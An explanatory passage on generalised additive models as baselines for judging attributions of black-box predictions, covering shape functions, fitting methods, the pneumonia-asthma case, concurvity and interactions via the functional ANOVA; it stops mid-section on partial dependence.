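# Generalised additive models as a baseline for explaining the predictions of black-box AI models

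## What is a generalised additive model, and what is attribution?

A generalised additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by adding up contributions, one from each input variable, or feature. A GAM for the risk of heart disease might add one number that depends only on the patient's age, one that depends only on blood pressure and one that depends only on weight, and then turn the total into a probability. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, proposed GAMs as an extension of linear regression that replaces the straight line for each feature with a curve whose shape is estimated from the data.

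Interest in GAMs has grown with the use of black-box models in machine learning. A black-box model is one whose outputs people can observe but whose structure doesn't let them read the reasons for those outputs. A deep neural network is a black box in this sense even if all its weights are published, because each prediction passes through many layers of nonlinear computation. A forest of several hundred decision trees is also a black box. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) similarly treats a model as a black box if it is very hard to work out why it made a specific prediction. The paper describes GAMs as a long-standing alternative, popular in healthcare, finance and forensics.

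### Attributing one prediction to its features

Attribution tries to explain a model's individual predictions. Given a model F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the output F(x). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a definition of this kind and use it, for example, to identify which pixels led an image classifier to its label. They also want the contributions to add up to the difference between F(x) and the model's output at a chosen reference input, a property they call completeness.

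More than one set of attributions can satisfy completeness. Take a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, so that its output rises from 0 at the point (0, 0) to 1 at the point (1, 3). Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, attributes the whole change to the first input. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could have changed, attributes half to each input. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the methods seems "somewhat subjective".

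The same difficulty makes attribution methods hard to test. If an attribution looks wrong, the method may have failed, or the model may be relying on something odd. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would reliably distinguish these cases, so they argued from axioms instead.

A GAM avoids the problem because its output is already a sum. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2024) explains that each term depends on a single feature and the terms add up to the output, so a term's value can count as that feature's contribution. A GAM therefore needs no separate attribution method, which makes it a candidate baseline for judging explanations of opaque models.

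### The formula

A GAM with p features has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is the outcome and E[y] is its expected value for a case with these features. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the probability of a yes. The constant b is the same for every case. Each fⱼ is a shape function (statisticians also call it a smooth term), the curve that turns the value of feature j into its contribution. If every shape function is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary linear or logistic regression.

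In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) fitted an additive model to predict the compressive strength of 1,030 samples of concrete. The shape function for cement was almost straight, while those for water and for the age of the concrete bent in complicated ways. A linear model would have given water and age one slope each, and Lou and colleagues warn that those slopes would have misled an analyst who read them as the features' contributions.

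The formula has no term that takes two features at once, so a GAM cannot represent an interaction, such as a drug that helps only older patients. Hastie and Tibshirani accepted this restriction because estimating an unrestricted function requires averaging the outcomes of similar cases, which are scarce when there are many features. Dividing each of six features into ten intervals, for example, creates a million cells to fill with data. A GAM needs only one curve per feature, and every case helps to estimate every curve.

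The function g is the link function. It connects the scale on which contributions add to the scale of the prediction. When the outcome is a quantity such as strength or price, g usually does nothing. For a probability p the usual choice is the log-odds, or logit:

g(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and in reverse p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) for a total s

A log-odds of 0 is a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of −2.2 and +2.2 are probabilities of about 0.1 and 0.9. Adding probabilities directly could produce a total below 0 or above 1, whereas any total on the log-odds scale converts to a valid probability. Hastie and Tibshirani mention another advantage for medicine, which is that the established risk in a population enters the log-odds only as an added constant, so the curves can describe what raises or lowers that risk.

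The data cannot determine how high each curve should sit, because adding 5 to every value of f₁ and subtracting 5 from b changes no prediction. By convention, modellers therefore require each shape function to average zero over the training data, and b absorbs the overall level. Wood (2020), in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, points out that this convention also gives the narrowest confidence intervals for the curves, and that simpler conventions often give extremely wide intervals.

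Centring matters for attribution because it sets the baseline for each contribution. A contribution of +0.8 from age means that this patient's age adds 0.8 more to the score than age adds on average. A contribution of zero means that this patient's age has an average effect, not that age is irrelevant to the model. Centring the same curves on an older group of patients would change every age contribution but leave the predictions unchanged.

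### A worked example in log-odds

Suppose a GAM for a disease has the constant b = −2.0. For one patient the age curve gives +0.8, the blood pressure curve +0.4 and the weight curve −0.2. The total is −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.2 = −1.0, and the predicted probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.0), or about 0.27.

On the log-odds scale, age contributes +0.8, blood pressure +0.4 and weight −0.2, which completes the attribution. On the probability scale, the constant alone gives 0.119 and the full model gives 0.269, so the three features together raise the probability by 0.150. Age's share of that rise depends on the order in which the features are added.

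| Order of counting | Age | Blood pressure | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, blood pressure, weight | +0.112 | +0.079 | −0.041 | +0.150 |
| Weight, blood pressure, age | +0.127 | +0.042 | −0.019 | +0.150 |

If age is counted first, it raises the probability from 0.119 to 0.231, a rise of 0.112. If it is counted last, it raises the probability from 0.142 to 0.269, a rise of 0.127. The rise is 0.142 if age comes straight after blood pressure, and 0.098 if it comes straight after weight. The model is the same in every case. The rises differ because the conversion from log-odds to probability follows an S-shaped curve that is steeper near 0.5 than near 0, so the same 0.8 step in log-odds raises the probability more when it starts from a higher value in this range.

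The age term multiplies the odds of disease by e^0.8, or about 2.2, whatever order the terms are added in. The contributions in a GAM are therefore exact, but only on the scale of the link function. An explanation of a black box in probabilities can give different numbers from a GAM's curves in log-odds even when both are correct.

### How the curves are fitted

In the simplest case, an analyst has a single feature and a set of noisy points, and wants a curve that follows the trend without fitting the noise.

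The usual building block is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined end to end. The analyst fixes a set of K simple functions b₁(x), …, b_K(x), called a basis, and writes the unknown curve as a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = β₁b₁(x) + β₂b₂(x) + … + β_K b_K(x)

The basis functions are known in advance, so the search for a curve becomes a search for K numbers, as in linear regression. A generous basis would still let the curve wiggle through the noise. To prevent this, the fitting procedure maximises

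(log-likelihood of the data) − (λ/2) ∫ f″(x)² dx

The integral adds up the squared second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, so it is zero for a straight line and large for a jagged curve. The number λ sets how heavily bending is penalised. Since f is a weighted sum of known functions, f″ is too, and the integral equals βᵀSβ, a quadratic expression in the weights β. The matrix S depends only on the basis. The problem is therefore small enough to compute directly.

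Wood fits the same 100 data points with the same 16 basis functions at increasing values of λ. The integral falls from 377,000 to 110,000 and then to 2,500, and the fitted curve goes from jagged to gentle. The curve has all 16 degrees of freedom at λ = 0 and approaches a straight line, which has two, as λ grows without limit. Software can choose λ by cross-validation, which leaves out each point in turn and finds the value that best predicts the missing points, or by a related criterion based on likelihood. In Wood's example of annual global temperatures, the basis had 50 functions and the chosen penalty left the equivalent of 11.7 free parameters.

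With several features, the curves have to share the outcome among them. The original method for this is backfitting:

1. Set b to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Subtract b and all the curves except f₁ from the outcome. Smooth what is left, the partial residual, against the first feature. The result, centred at zero, is the new f₁.
3. Do the same for the second feature, using the new f₁, and so on through all p features.
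4. Go back to the first feature and repeat until the prediction error stops falling.

A small example shows why backfitting has to repeat its passes. Let the true outcome be x₁ + x₂, where the two features have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, and let the smoother be a straight line. On the first pass, f₁ gets a slope of 1.5 because x₁ also picks up half of x₂'s effect. f₂ then gets a slope of 0.75. On the next pass the slopes become 1.125 and 0.94, then 1.03 and 0.98, and both approach the correct value of 1. Hastie and Tibshirani cite a proof that backfitting with straight-line smoothers always converges to the ordinary regression answer. With curves, the fitted total is unique, but the way it is divided between related features may not be.

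Yes-or-no outcomes need one more layer, since the log-odds of a single 0 or 1 is infinite. Hastie and Tibshirani replace each outcome y with a working value on the log-odds scale, computed from the current total s and probability p:

z = s + (y − p) / (p(1 − p))

For the patient in the example above, with s = −1.0 and p = 0.27, the working value z is about 2.72 if the disease is present and −2.37 if it is absent. Backfitting then runs on these working values, weighting each case by p(1 − p), and the fitted curves give new totals, probabilities and working values. This cycle, called local scoring, repeats until the fit no longer improves.

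They used it to predict whether 306 patients would survive for five years after breast cancer surgery at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The features were the patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of lymph nodes with cancer. A model with straight lines accounted for 7 per cent of the deviance (the counterpart of unexplained variance for yes-or-no data), and the additive model for 13 per cent. Without the node count, an additive model in age and year accounted for 2 per cent. All three figures are low, which shows that a model can be easy to read and still predict little.

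### From splines to trees and neural networks

The 1986 paper mostly used a simpler smoother than splines, a straight line refitted in a moving window. Hastie and Tibshirani soon put cubic splines into the same algorithm, in *Generalized Additive Models, Cubic Splines and Penalized Likelihood*. Later software dropped backfitting. Wood explains that one can place the basis functions of all the features side by side and solve for every weight at once, with a separate λ for each curve. Statisticians still work this way. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026), for example, treats additive models with penalised splines as a standard case.

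Machine-learning researchers wanted curves that could jump, so Lou and colleagues tried small decision trees in place of splines when they compared ways of fitting GAMs on six regression and six classification datasets. Each tree could split on only one feature, so the sum was still a GAM. They preferred to fit the trees by boosting, which visits the features in turn, fits small trees to the remaining error, and adds the result to that feature's curve, whereas backfitting replaces the old curve with a new one. To make the result more stable, they averaged 100 trees at each step, each grown on a different random sample of the data. The best version cut the prediction loss by about 5 per cent on average compared with splines. Its descendant, the explainable boosting machine, is the tree-based GAM that recent papers such as *BAM* (2026) describe first.

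*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021) made each shape function a small neural network with one input and one output. A typical one has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. The networks train together by gradient descent, like any deep network, and the model adds their outputs.

Ordinary neural networks produce curves that are too smooth for this purpose. Agarwal and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset of 100 evenly spaced inputs, each with its own randomly chosen probability and 100 yes-or-no labels drawn from it. After 10,000 passes over the data, a standard network with 1,024 hidden units still fitted a fairly smooth curve to the jagged pattern. They then changed the hidden unit to multiply its input by e^w instead of the weight w, which lets a small change in w produce a very steep slope. The new network followed the jumps far better. This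 matters in practice because real data can also contain jumps. In a set of intensive-care records, the mortality curves for bilirubin and for a measure of blood oxygen have sharp steps that correspond to real patterns in the data.

Training one network per feature takes many parameters when there are many features. Radenovic and colleagues therefore trained a single network to produce 100 basis functions that all the features share, and gave each feature its own weights on them. In their standard set-up, a neural additive model needs 6,402 parameters per feature, while the shared version needs 62,820 parameters plus 101 per feature. The two models are about the same size at ten features, and the shared version is about 39 times smaller at a thousand. Kishimoto and colleagues reduced model size by adding a layer that selects during training which features receive a network.

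The formula has not changed since 1986, but the fitting method affects the attribution. A spline spreads a sudden jump over neighbouring values of the feature, which changes the contributions near the jump.

### What "baseline" means

A GAM can serve as a baseline for a black box in three ways: as a rival, a surrogate or a test case. All three use the same formula, but they give different kinds of evidence.

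A GAM baseline is most often a rival to the black box, trained on the same features and true outcomes and compared on accuracy. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares seven GAM-based models with five black boxes on 20 datasets, and *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) systematically reviews such comparisons in applied work. If the GAM predicts as well, a user may not need the black box or explanations of it. But the GAM's curves don't explain the black box, because two equally accurate models can rely on different features, especially when several features carry the same information.

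A surrogate trains on the black box's outputs instead, a procedure known as distillation. For example, if a lender has an opaque credit model, a rival GAM would learn from records of who repaid, while a surrogate GAM would learn from the scores that the lender's model assigned. A good surrogate has to reproduce any mistakes in those scores, because it is judged on fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the black box, rather than on accuracy about the world. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, also distinguish a surrogate from an explanation. A fitted surrogate shows how well an additive model can imitate the black box, but not how much of that fidelity an existing explanation method achieves, so they include a directly fitted spline GAM for comparison.

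As a test case, the GAM takes the place of the black box. A researcher picks a model whose curves are known, gives an attribution method access to its outputs alone, and checks the resulting numbers against the curves. Lou and colleagues supply a convenient example, though they used it to illustrate curve fitting. They generated 10,000 points from

y = x₁ + x₂² + √x₃ + log(x₄) + exp(x₅) + 2 sin(x₆) + noise

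For a case with x₂ = 1.5, the correct contribution of x₂ is 2.25 minus the average of x₂² over the data. Knowing the correct answer partly addresses the difficulty that Sundararajan and colleagues raised, because a surprising attribution can't be blamed on the model when we can see how the model works. A correct attribution reflects the fitted GAM's curves, even if they differ slightly from the true ones. Good results on an additive model are also limited evidence that an attribution method will work on black boxes, whose features may interact.

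In attribution papers, "baseline" has another meaning. It is a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. Sundararajan and colleagues measure every contribution relative to such an input, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses the name "baseline attribution methods" for a whole class of methods. From here on, "reference input" refers to such an input, and "baseline" always refers to a model.

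## How far can an additive model's own curves be trusted?

An explanation of a black box is usually a simpler approximation of it, so it can misdescribe the model. A GAM's curves can't be wrong in this way, because the model makes its predictions by adding them up. Anyone who can query the model can check this from outside. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) recovers the curves of any GAM by comparing its outputs for pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. If two patients differ only in age, the constant and all the other terms cancel, and the difference between their scores is the difference between two points on the age curve. Repeating this for every age in the data gives the whole curve, up to a constant that centring fixes. A fitted GAM therefore has exactly one set of centred curves. They describe the model without error but may still mislead about the world, as they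 did in a well-known medical case.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

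Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) why a project on pneumonia risk never used its neural networks on patients. A simpler system that learned readable rules had produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that took asthma as a sign of low risk would have sent home people who were in danger. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct that one, but they couldn't tell what other misleading patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

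Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They trained a tree-based additive model with ten extra terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.854 for a plain GAM, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but now it was one of 56 graphs that a doctor could look at. To repair the model, one can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Every term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall.

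The graphs also showed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had such an odd shape that they checked the data and found no rates between 40 and 120. Apparently every rate in that range had been recorded as 0, for "normal".

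Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know who will die under the care that patients now receive, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without that care.

### Why a contribution is not a causal effect

A causal effect is the amount by which the outcome would change if somebody changed the feature. A feature's contribution can differ from its causal effect when something that the model leaves out varies along with the feature. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove exactly how. Let the expected outcome be a constant plus a function f of the input X plus a function h of some other variable Z. A model that minimises squared error without access to Z learns

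f(x) + E[h(Z) | X = x]

The second part is the average effect of Z among cases with that value of X, and the curve for X includes all of it.

This can reverse a term's sign, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that asthma itself raises a patient's risk score by 0.5 and that immediate intensive care lowers it by 1.2. If 90 per cent of asthmatics and 10 per cent of other patients get that care, and the model has no record of it, the asthma term is 0.5 − 1.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −0.46. The hospital couldn't use this figure to decide whether to stop rushing asthmatics to intensive care, though it is arguably still the causal effect of having asthma in a hospital with this practice.

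Sometimes a feature's contribution isn't an effect of the feature at all. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. For one high-risk patient, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including several used in chemotherapy, and together added just over 1.5 to the log-odds. The doses suggested a cancer that was responding badly to treatment, so the contributions don't show that withholding the drugs would have kept the patient out of hospital. Pfeuffer and colleagues give a similar example with brain scans. If men in the data misuse alcohol more often, a network that predicts misuse from scans will assign a higher probability to any brain that looks male, even one without any sign of the disorder.

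If the missing variable was recorded, adding it to the model can correct the other curves. In the earlier backfitting example, x₁ had a slope of 1.5 when the model left out x₂ and 1 when it included x₂. This correction works only if the two features differ often enough in the data for the model to separate their effects.

### When two features carry the same information

Suppose a hospital takes every patient's temperature with two thermometers, whose readings never differ by more than 0.1 °C and average 37 °C. Three GAMs could score a patient who reads 39 °C on both as follows.

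| Model | Log-odds per degree (first, second) | Contribution of first | Contribution of second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| B | 1, 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| C | 2, −1 | +4 | −2 | +2 |

For any patient, the three models' totals differ by at most 0.15, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one model over the others. Yet a high reading on the second thermometer raises the predicted risk in model A, has no effect on it in model B and lowers it in model C. Centring the curves doesn't remove this disagreement, because the curves in all three models already average zero.

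*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes the general form of concurvity, in which some function h(xᵢ) of one feature is approximately a sum of functions hⱼ(xⱼ) of the others. A modeller can then add any multiple of h to the curve for xᵢ, subtract the same multiple of each hⱼ from the other curves, and get nearly the same predictions.

An additive model's curves can be ambiguous even when its features are uncorrelated. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) took a normally distributed variable Z and gave a neural additive model the features Z and |Z|, whose correlation is zero. The outcome was |Z|. The model could use the second feature directly or bend the curve for the first into the same shape. It did some of both, and the two fitted contributions had a correlation of 0.92. Flexible curves make the problem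 worse. Pfeuffer and colleagues point out that, on a limited sample, a large network for one variable can match a function of another at every training point. The training error then doesn't determine how the effect is divided between the two terms, so the curves can vary even when the predictions are stable.

On real data, some curves are less reliable than others. Siems and colleagues trained 60 neural additive models on California house prices, changing only the random starting weights. The importance of median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, was stable across runs. The importance of strongly correlated features, such as the numbers of bedrooms and households in a district, varied much more, and the curves for households and population largely cancelled each other out.

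Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, reports more encouraging results on the same dataset. Four very different fitting procedures, including backfitting and boosted trees, produced matching curves where data were plentiful and differed mainly in the sparse tails. But Di Cecco doesn't treat this as proof that the data determine the curves. The average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, and the procedures may produce matching curves for them partly because they all favour smooth curves.

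### Equally accurate methods, different curves

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of training additive models on ten classification datasets. Four of the methods (explainable boosting machines, XGBoost restricted to one-split trees, splines, and a "fused lasso" method that favours flat stretches) had average AUCs between 86.4 and 86.6 per cent but often produced conflicting curves.

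One of the datasets, COMPAS, records whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, went on to reoffend. A spline GAM showed a strong effect of race. A boosted-tree GAM that always splits next on the most informative feature showed almost none, with an AUC of 74.5 per cent against the spline's 74.3. An auditor checking for racial bias would have reached opposite conclusions from the two models, although they predict about equally well. Chang and colleagues argue that the flat race curve is the dangerous one, since a model that favours using few features can move the effect of race into features correlated with it. For the same reason, setting the asthma term to zero may not fully repair the pneumonia model. It removes only the part of the effect that the fitting method assigned to that term, and a correlated feature such as wheezing may hold some of the rest.

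GAMs can also disagree about the shape of a single curve. In a set of intensive-care records, the tree-based GAMs found dips in the risk of death at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors step up treatment at those thresholds. The splines smoothed the dips away. For a measure of blood oxygen, missing values had been replaced with the average, 332, and most of the patients without a measurement were fairly healthy. The resulting sharp drop in risk at 332 distorted the spline between 300 and 600, making it understate the risk for patients in that range.

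Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs overall, but their test on known curves was less favourable to them. They kept the real features, generated new outcomes from GAMs they had already fitted, and checked how well each method recovered the generating curves. Each method did best on data generated by its own kind of GAM, and none was reliable across all the generators. When the true blood-pressure curve was a smooth spline, for example, the trees put a jump at 225. The methods were scored from 0 for the worst of those compared to 100 for the best, and Chang and colleagues took each method's lowest score across the generators. These lowest scores averaged 54 for the fused lasso, 52 for XGBoost, 38 for explainable boosting machines and 35 for splines.

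### Penalising concurvity

Siems and colleagues proposed a penalty that directly targets traded credit. During training, they compute the correlation between the contributions of every pair of features, average the absolute values, and add a multiple of that average to the prediction error. This penalises curves that duplicate or cancel each other. On the California data, the penalty cut the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 but raised the typical prediction error from 0.59 to 0.66. Feature importances became more consistent between runs, and the cancelling curves for households and population shrank towards zero.

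But stable curves aren't necessarily correct. When Siems and colleagues gave the model two identical features, the penalty made it use one and drop the other, and chance decided which. Zhang and colleagues object that an analyst learns nothing about the data from such a choice. In their example, from a 2022 paper by Kovács, the outcome depends directly on three features, one of which is the square of a fourth feature plus a little noise. Their models with the correct three features had a typical error of 0.528, and models with the fourth feature swapped in had 0.539, a gap about as large as the variation between random starts. They suggest showing experts several good models instead of one. They also found that penalised curves can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. The penalty may not even remove the correlations. *Breaking the Black Box* (2025) applied it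 to an additive model of seismic data, and the highest remaining correlation between two components was 0.961.

A more basic objection is that if two correlated features both matter, their true contributions are also correlated. In the backfitting example, the correct contributions are x₁ and x₂, which have a correlation of 0.5, so a penalty that forced that correlation to zero would make at least one of them wrong. Pfeuffer and colleagues make a similar argument about methods that decorrelate predictions from a known confounder. They instead train the network first, then use a separate part of the data to refit only its last layer together with the confounder. In simulations, this recovered the true effect from smaller samples than training everything at once.

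### Questions that the curves don't answer at a glance

Reading a feature's contribution takes one look at its curve, but answering other reasonable questions about the same prediction can take far longer. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied how the computing time for several such questions grows with model size.

One such question is which smallest set of features fixes the prediction, so that the predicted class stays the same whatever values the other features take. In the worked example in log-odds, the patient's total is −1.0, which counts as "no disease" because it is below zero. Age contributes +0.8, blood pressure +0.4 and weight −0.2. Suppose the three curves peak at +1.5, +1.5 and +1.0. Then changing age could add at most 0.7 to the total, blood pressure 1.1 and weight 1.2. The quickest way to find the set is to fix the features in order of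 how much they could add, starting with the largest. With weight fixed, the other two could still raise the total to +0.8. With blood pressure fixed as well, age could raise it only to −0.3, so the smallest set is blood pressure and weight. Age isn't in the set, although it makes the largest contribution.

The sorting is quick, but finding the peak of each curve can be hard. If a feature has a short list of possible values, a computer can try them all. If the curve is a cubic spline, it can find the peak of each piece with school calculus. But a neural network or a large tree ensemble can have a narrow spike almost anywhere, even with a single input. Bassan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method can find the peak efficiently in every case.

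| Question | Short list of values, any curves | Wide or continuous range, splines | Wide or continuous range, networks or trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of features that fixes the class | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Fewest features whose change could alter the class | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| SHAP values for a numerical output | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| SHAP values for a predicted class | Hard, but easy at low precision | Hard | Hard |
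| Whether a feature can ever affect the class | Hard | Easy if continuous, hard if discrete | Hard |

SHAP is an attribution method that averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. Bassan and colleagues assume independent features, so for a numerical output the calculation splits into separate problems, each of which needs only the average of one curve. A predicted class depends on whether the total passes a threshold, so the calculation has to count the combinations of other features that leave the total on either side, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as features are added. Rounding the contributions helps because many combinations then share the same total and the computer can count them together. For discrete inputs, deciding whether a feature ever matters is hard for a similar reason: a rare combination of the other features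 might bring the total close enough to the threshold for that feature to change the predicted class.

Many GAMs fall in the easy column. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that modellers usually divide each continuous feature into bins, which turns the feature's curve into a short list of steps.

### Using the contributions as the right answer

If a GAM is used to test other explanations, the right answer has to come from the particular fitted model being explained, on its link scale and with its own centring. A second GAM trained on the same data can't supply that answer, however accurate it is. The curves that generated the data can't either, because a correct explanation of the trees that learned a false jump at a blood pressure of 225 has to include the jump.

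Correlated features need more care. Model B in the thermometer example ignores the second thermometer, so an attribution method that credits each thermometer with +1 is wrong about model B. But the equal split is a sensible account of what the two readings indicate about the patient. A researcher can count it as an error only after deciding that the question is about the model. Similarly, if a method returns "blood pressure and weight" when age has the largest contribution, that may be the correct answer to a different question, so a GAM's contributions can't be used to mark the method down.

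## What happens when features interact?

In a GAM, changing one feature moves the total by the same amount whatever values the other features have. Most black boxes don't have this property. *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) defines two features as interacting if the change in output from changing one of them depends on the value of the other. If they don't interact, the model is a sum of two functions, one that doesn't use the first feature and one that doesn't use the second.

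The simplest example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. Suppose x₁ is 1 for patients who take a drug and 0 for everyone else, and x₂ is 1 for patients with a certain gene and 0 for everyone else. The drug then raises the output by 1 in patients with the gene and does nothing for the rest. Four outputs are enough to detect the interaction:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 1

This sum is 0 for any additive model, because each curve value is added once and subtracted once. So no choice of curves can reproduce f at all four points.

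Interaction is a property of the model, whereas feature dependence is a property of the data. A model can therefore have an interaction between two unrelated features, for example by multiplying them, or add two correlated features without any interaction.

Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the output. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that the logarithm of x₁x₂ is log x₁ + log x₂, which has no interaction. Conversely, the features in the worked example add in log-odds but interact on the probability scale.

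### The functional ANOVA

The functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") measures how much of a model is additive. It writes a function of p features as a constant, a main effect for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the features at once:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + f₁₂…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ)

With 20 features there are 190 pair terms and more than a million terms in total. The formula alone doesn't determine any of them, since the last term could be the whole function and all the others zero. If the features are independent, the terms become unique once we require each one except the constant to average zero over each of its features while its other features stay fixed. For example, the pair term f₁₂ must average zero over x₂ at every value of x₁, and over x₁ at every value of x₂.

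Only one set of terms meets this condition. Averaging both sides over all the features removes everything except the constant, so f₀ is the average output. Averaging over every feature except x₁ leaves f₀ + f₁(x₁), so the main effect f₁(x₁) is the average output at that value of x₁, minus f₀. The pair term is the average output at given values of x₁ and x₂, minus f₀, f₁(x₁) and f₂(x₂), and terms with more features are found in the same way. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace this construction to Hoeffding in 1948.

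When the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of the output. The additive share is then the fraction of that variance that comes from the main effects.

### The same product with different data

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, with averages μ₁ and μ₂. The functional ANOVA of their product is

x₁x₂ = μ₁μ₂ + μ₂(x₁ − μ₁) + μ₁(x₂ − μ₂) + (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂)

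When a model multiplies two independent features, x₁ and x₂, the slope of the main effect of x₁ is the average of x₂, so it depends on the data. If both features have average μ and variance σ², each main effect has variance μ²σ² and the interaction has variance σ⁴. The additive share of the variance is therefore 2μ² / (2μ² + σ²).

| Values of each feature | Main effect of x₁ | Additive share |
|---|---|---|
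| −1 or +1, equally likely | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 1, with 1 in 10% of cases | 0.1(x₁ − 0.1) | 0.18 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) | 0.67 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) | 0.86 |
| 0 or 1, with 1 in 90% of cases | 0.9(x₁ − 0.9) | 0.95 |

In the first row, both main effects are zero. The average output is 0 whether x₁ is −1 or +1, so one-feature curves would be flat even though the model depends entirely on these two features.

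When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the share is exactly 2/3. The best additive fit is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4, which predicts 3/4 at (1, 1), 1/4 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −1/4 at (0, 0). The correct outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the fit is off by 1/4 everywhere.

In the last row the share is about 0.95, although the function is still x₁x₂. The best additive fit is 0.9(x₁ + x₂) − 0.81. It predicts 0.99 at (1, 1) and 0.09 at the two mixed points, which is close, but it predicts −0.81 at (0, 0), where the correct output is 0. Any additive fit must be wrong at some point, because its four-point sum is 0 and the function's is 1. The fit with the smallest average squared error puts most of the error at (0, 0), which accounts for only 1 per cent of cases. An additive explanation can therefore be very bad for a rare patient even when the additive share is 0.95.

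The dependence on the data can also make a comparison between two groups misleading. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two populations in which the true relation is the same product, x₁x₂. In the first population, x₁ averages 1 and x₂ averages 0. In the second, x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages a nonzero number μ. The main effect of x₁ is therefore zero in the first population and μx₁ in the second. (The paper uses a related method, accumulated local effects, but the formula above gives the same answer for independent features.) If the populations were the patients of two hospitals, an analyst might conclude that x₁ matters more at the second hospital, when only the mix of patients differs. Quintero and colleagues prove that this error cannot arise if the decomposition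 doesn't depend on each population's own distribution, which an analyst could achieve by using one reference distribution for both groups.

Interactions also contribute to terms that involve fewer features. One of Friedman's simulated functions includes the product 15(x₄ + 0.4)(x₅ − 0.6)(x₆ + 0.2), where each feature averages zero. Multiplying it out gives, among other terms, a main effect of −1.8x₄ and a pair term of −9x₄x₆. A plot of the x₄ main effect alone would show a gentle downward slope, although the effect of x₄ can be strongly positive or strongly negative depending on x₅ and x₆.

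### Partial dependence and the best additive fit

The curves that analysts usually draw for a black box are partial dependence curves. The partial dependence of a model f on feature j is the average prediction when feature j has the value xⱼ and the other features vary as they do in the data:

PDⱼ(xⱼ) = E[f(xⱼ, X₋ⱼ)] ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ f(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)

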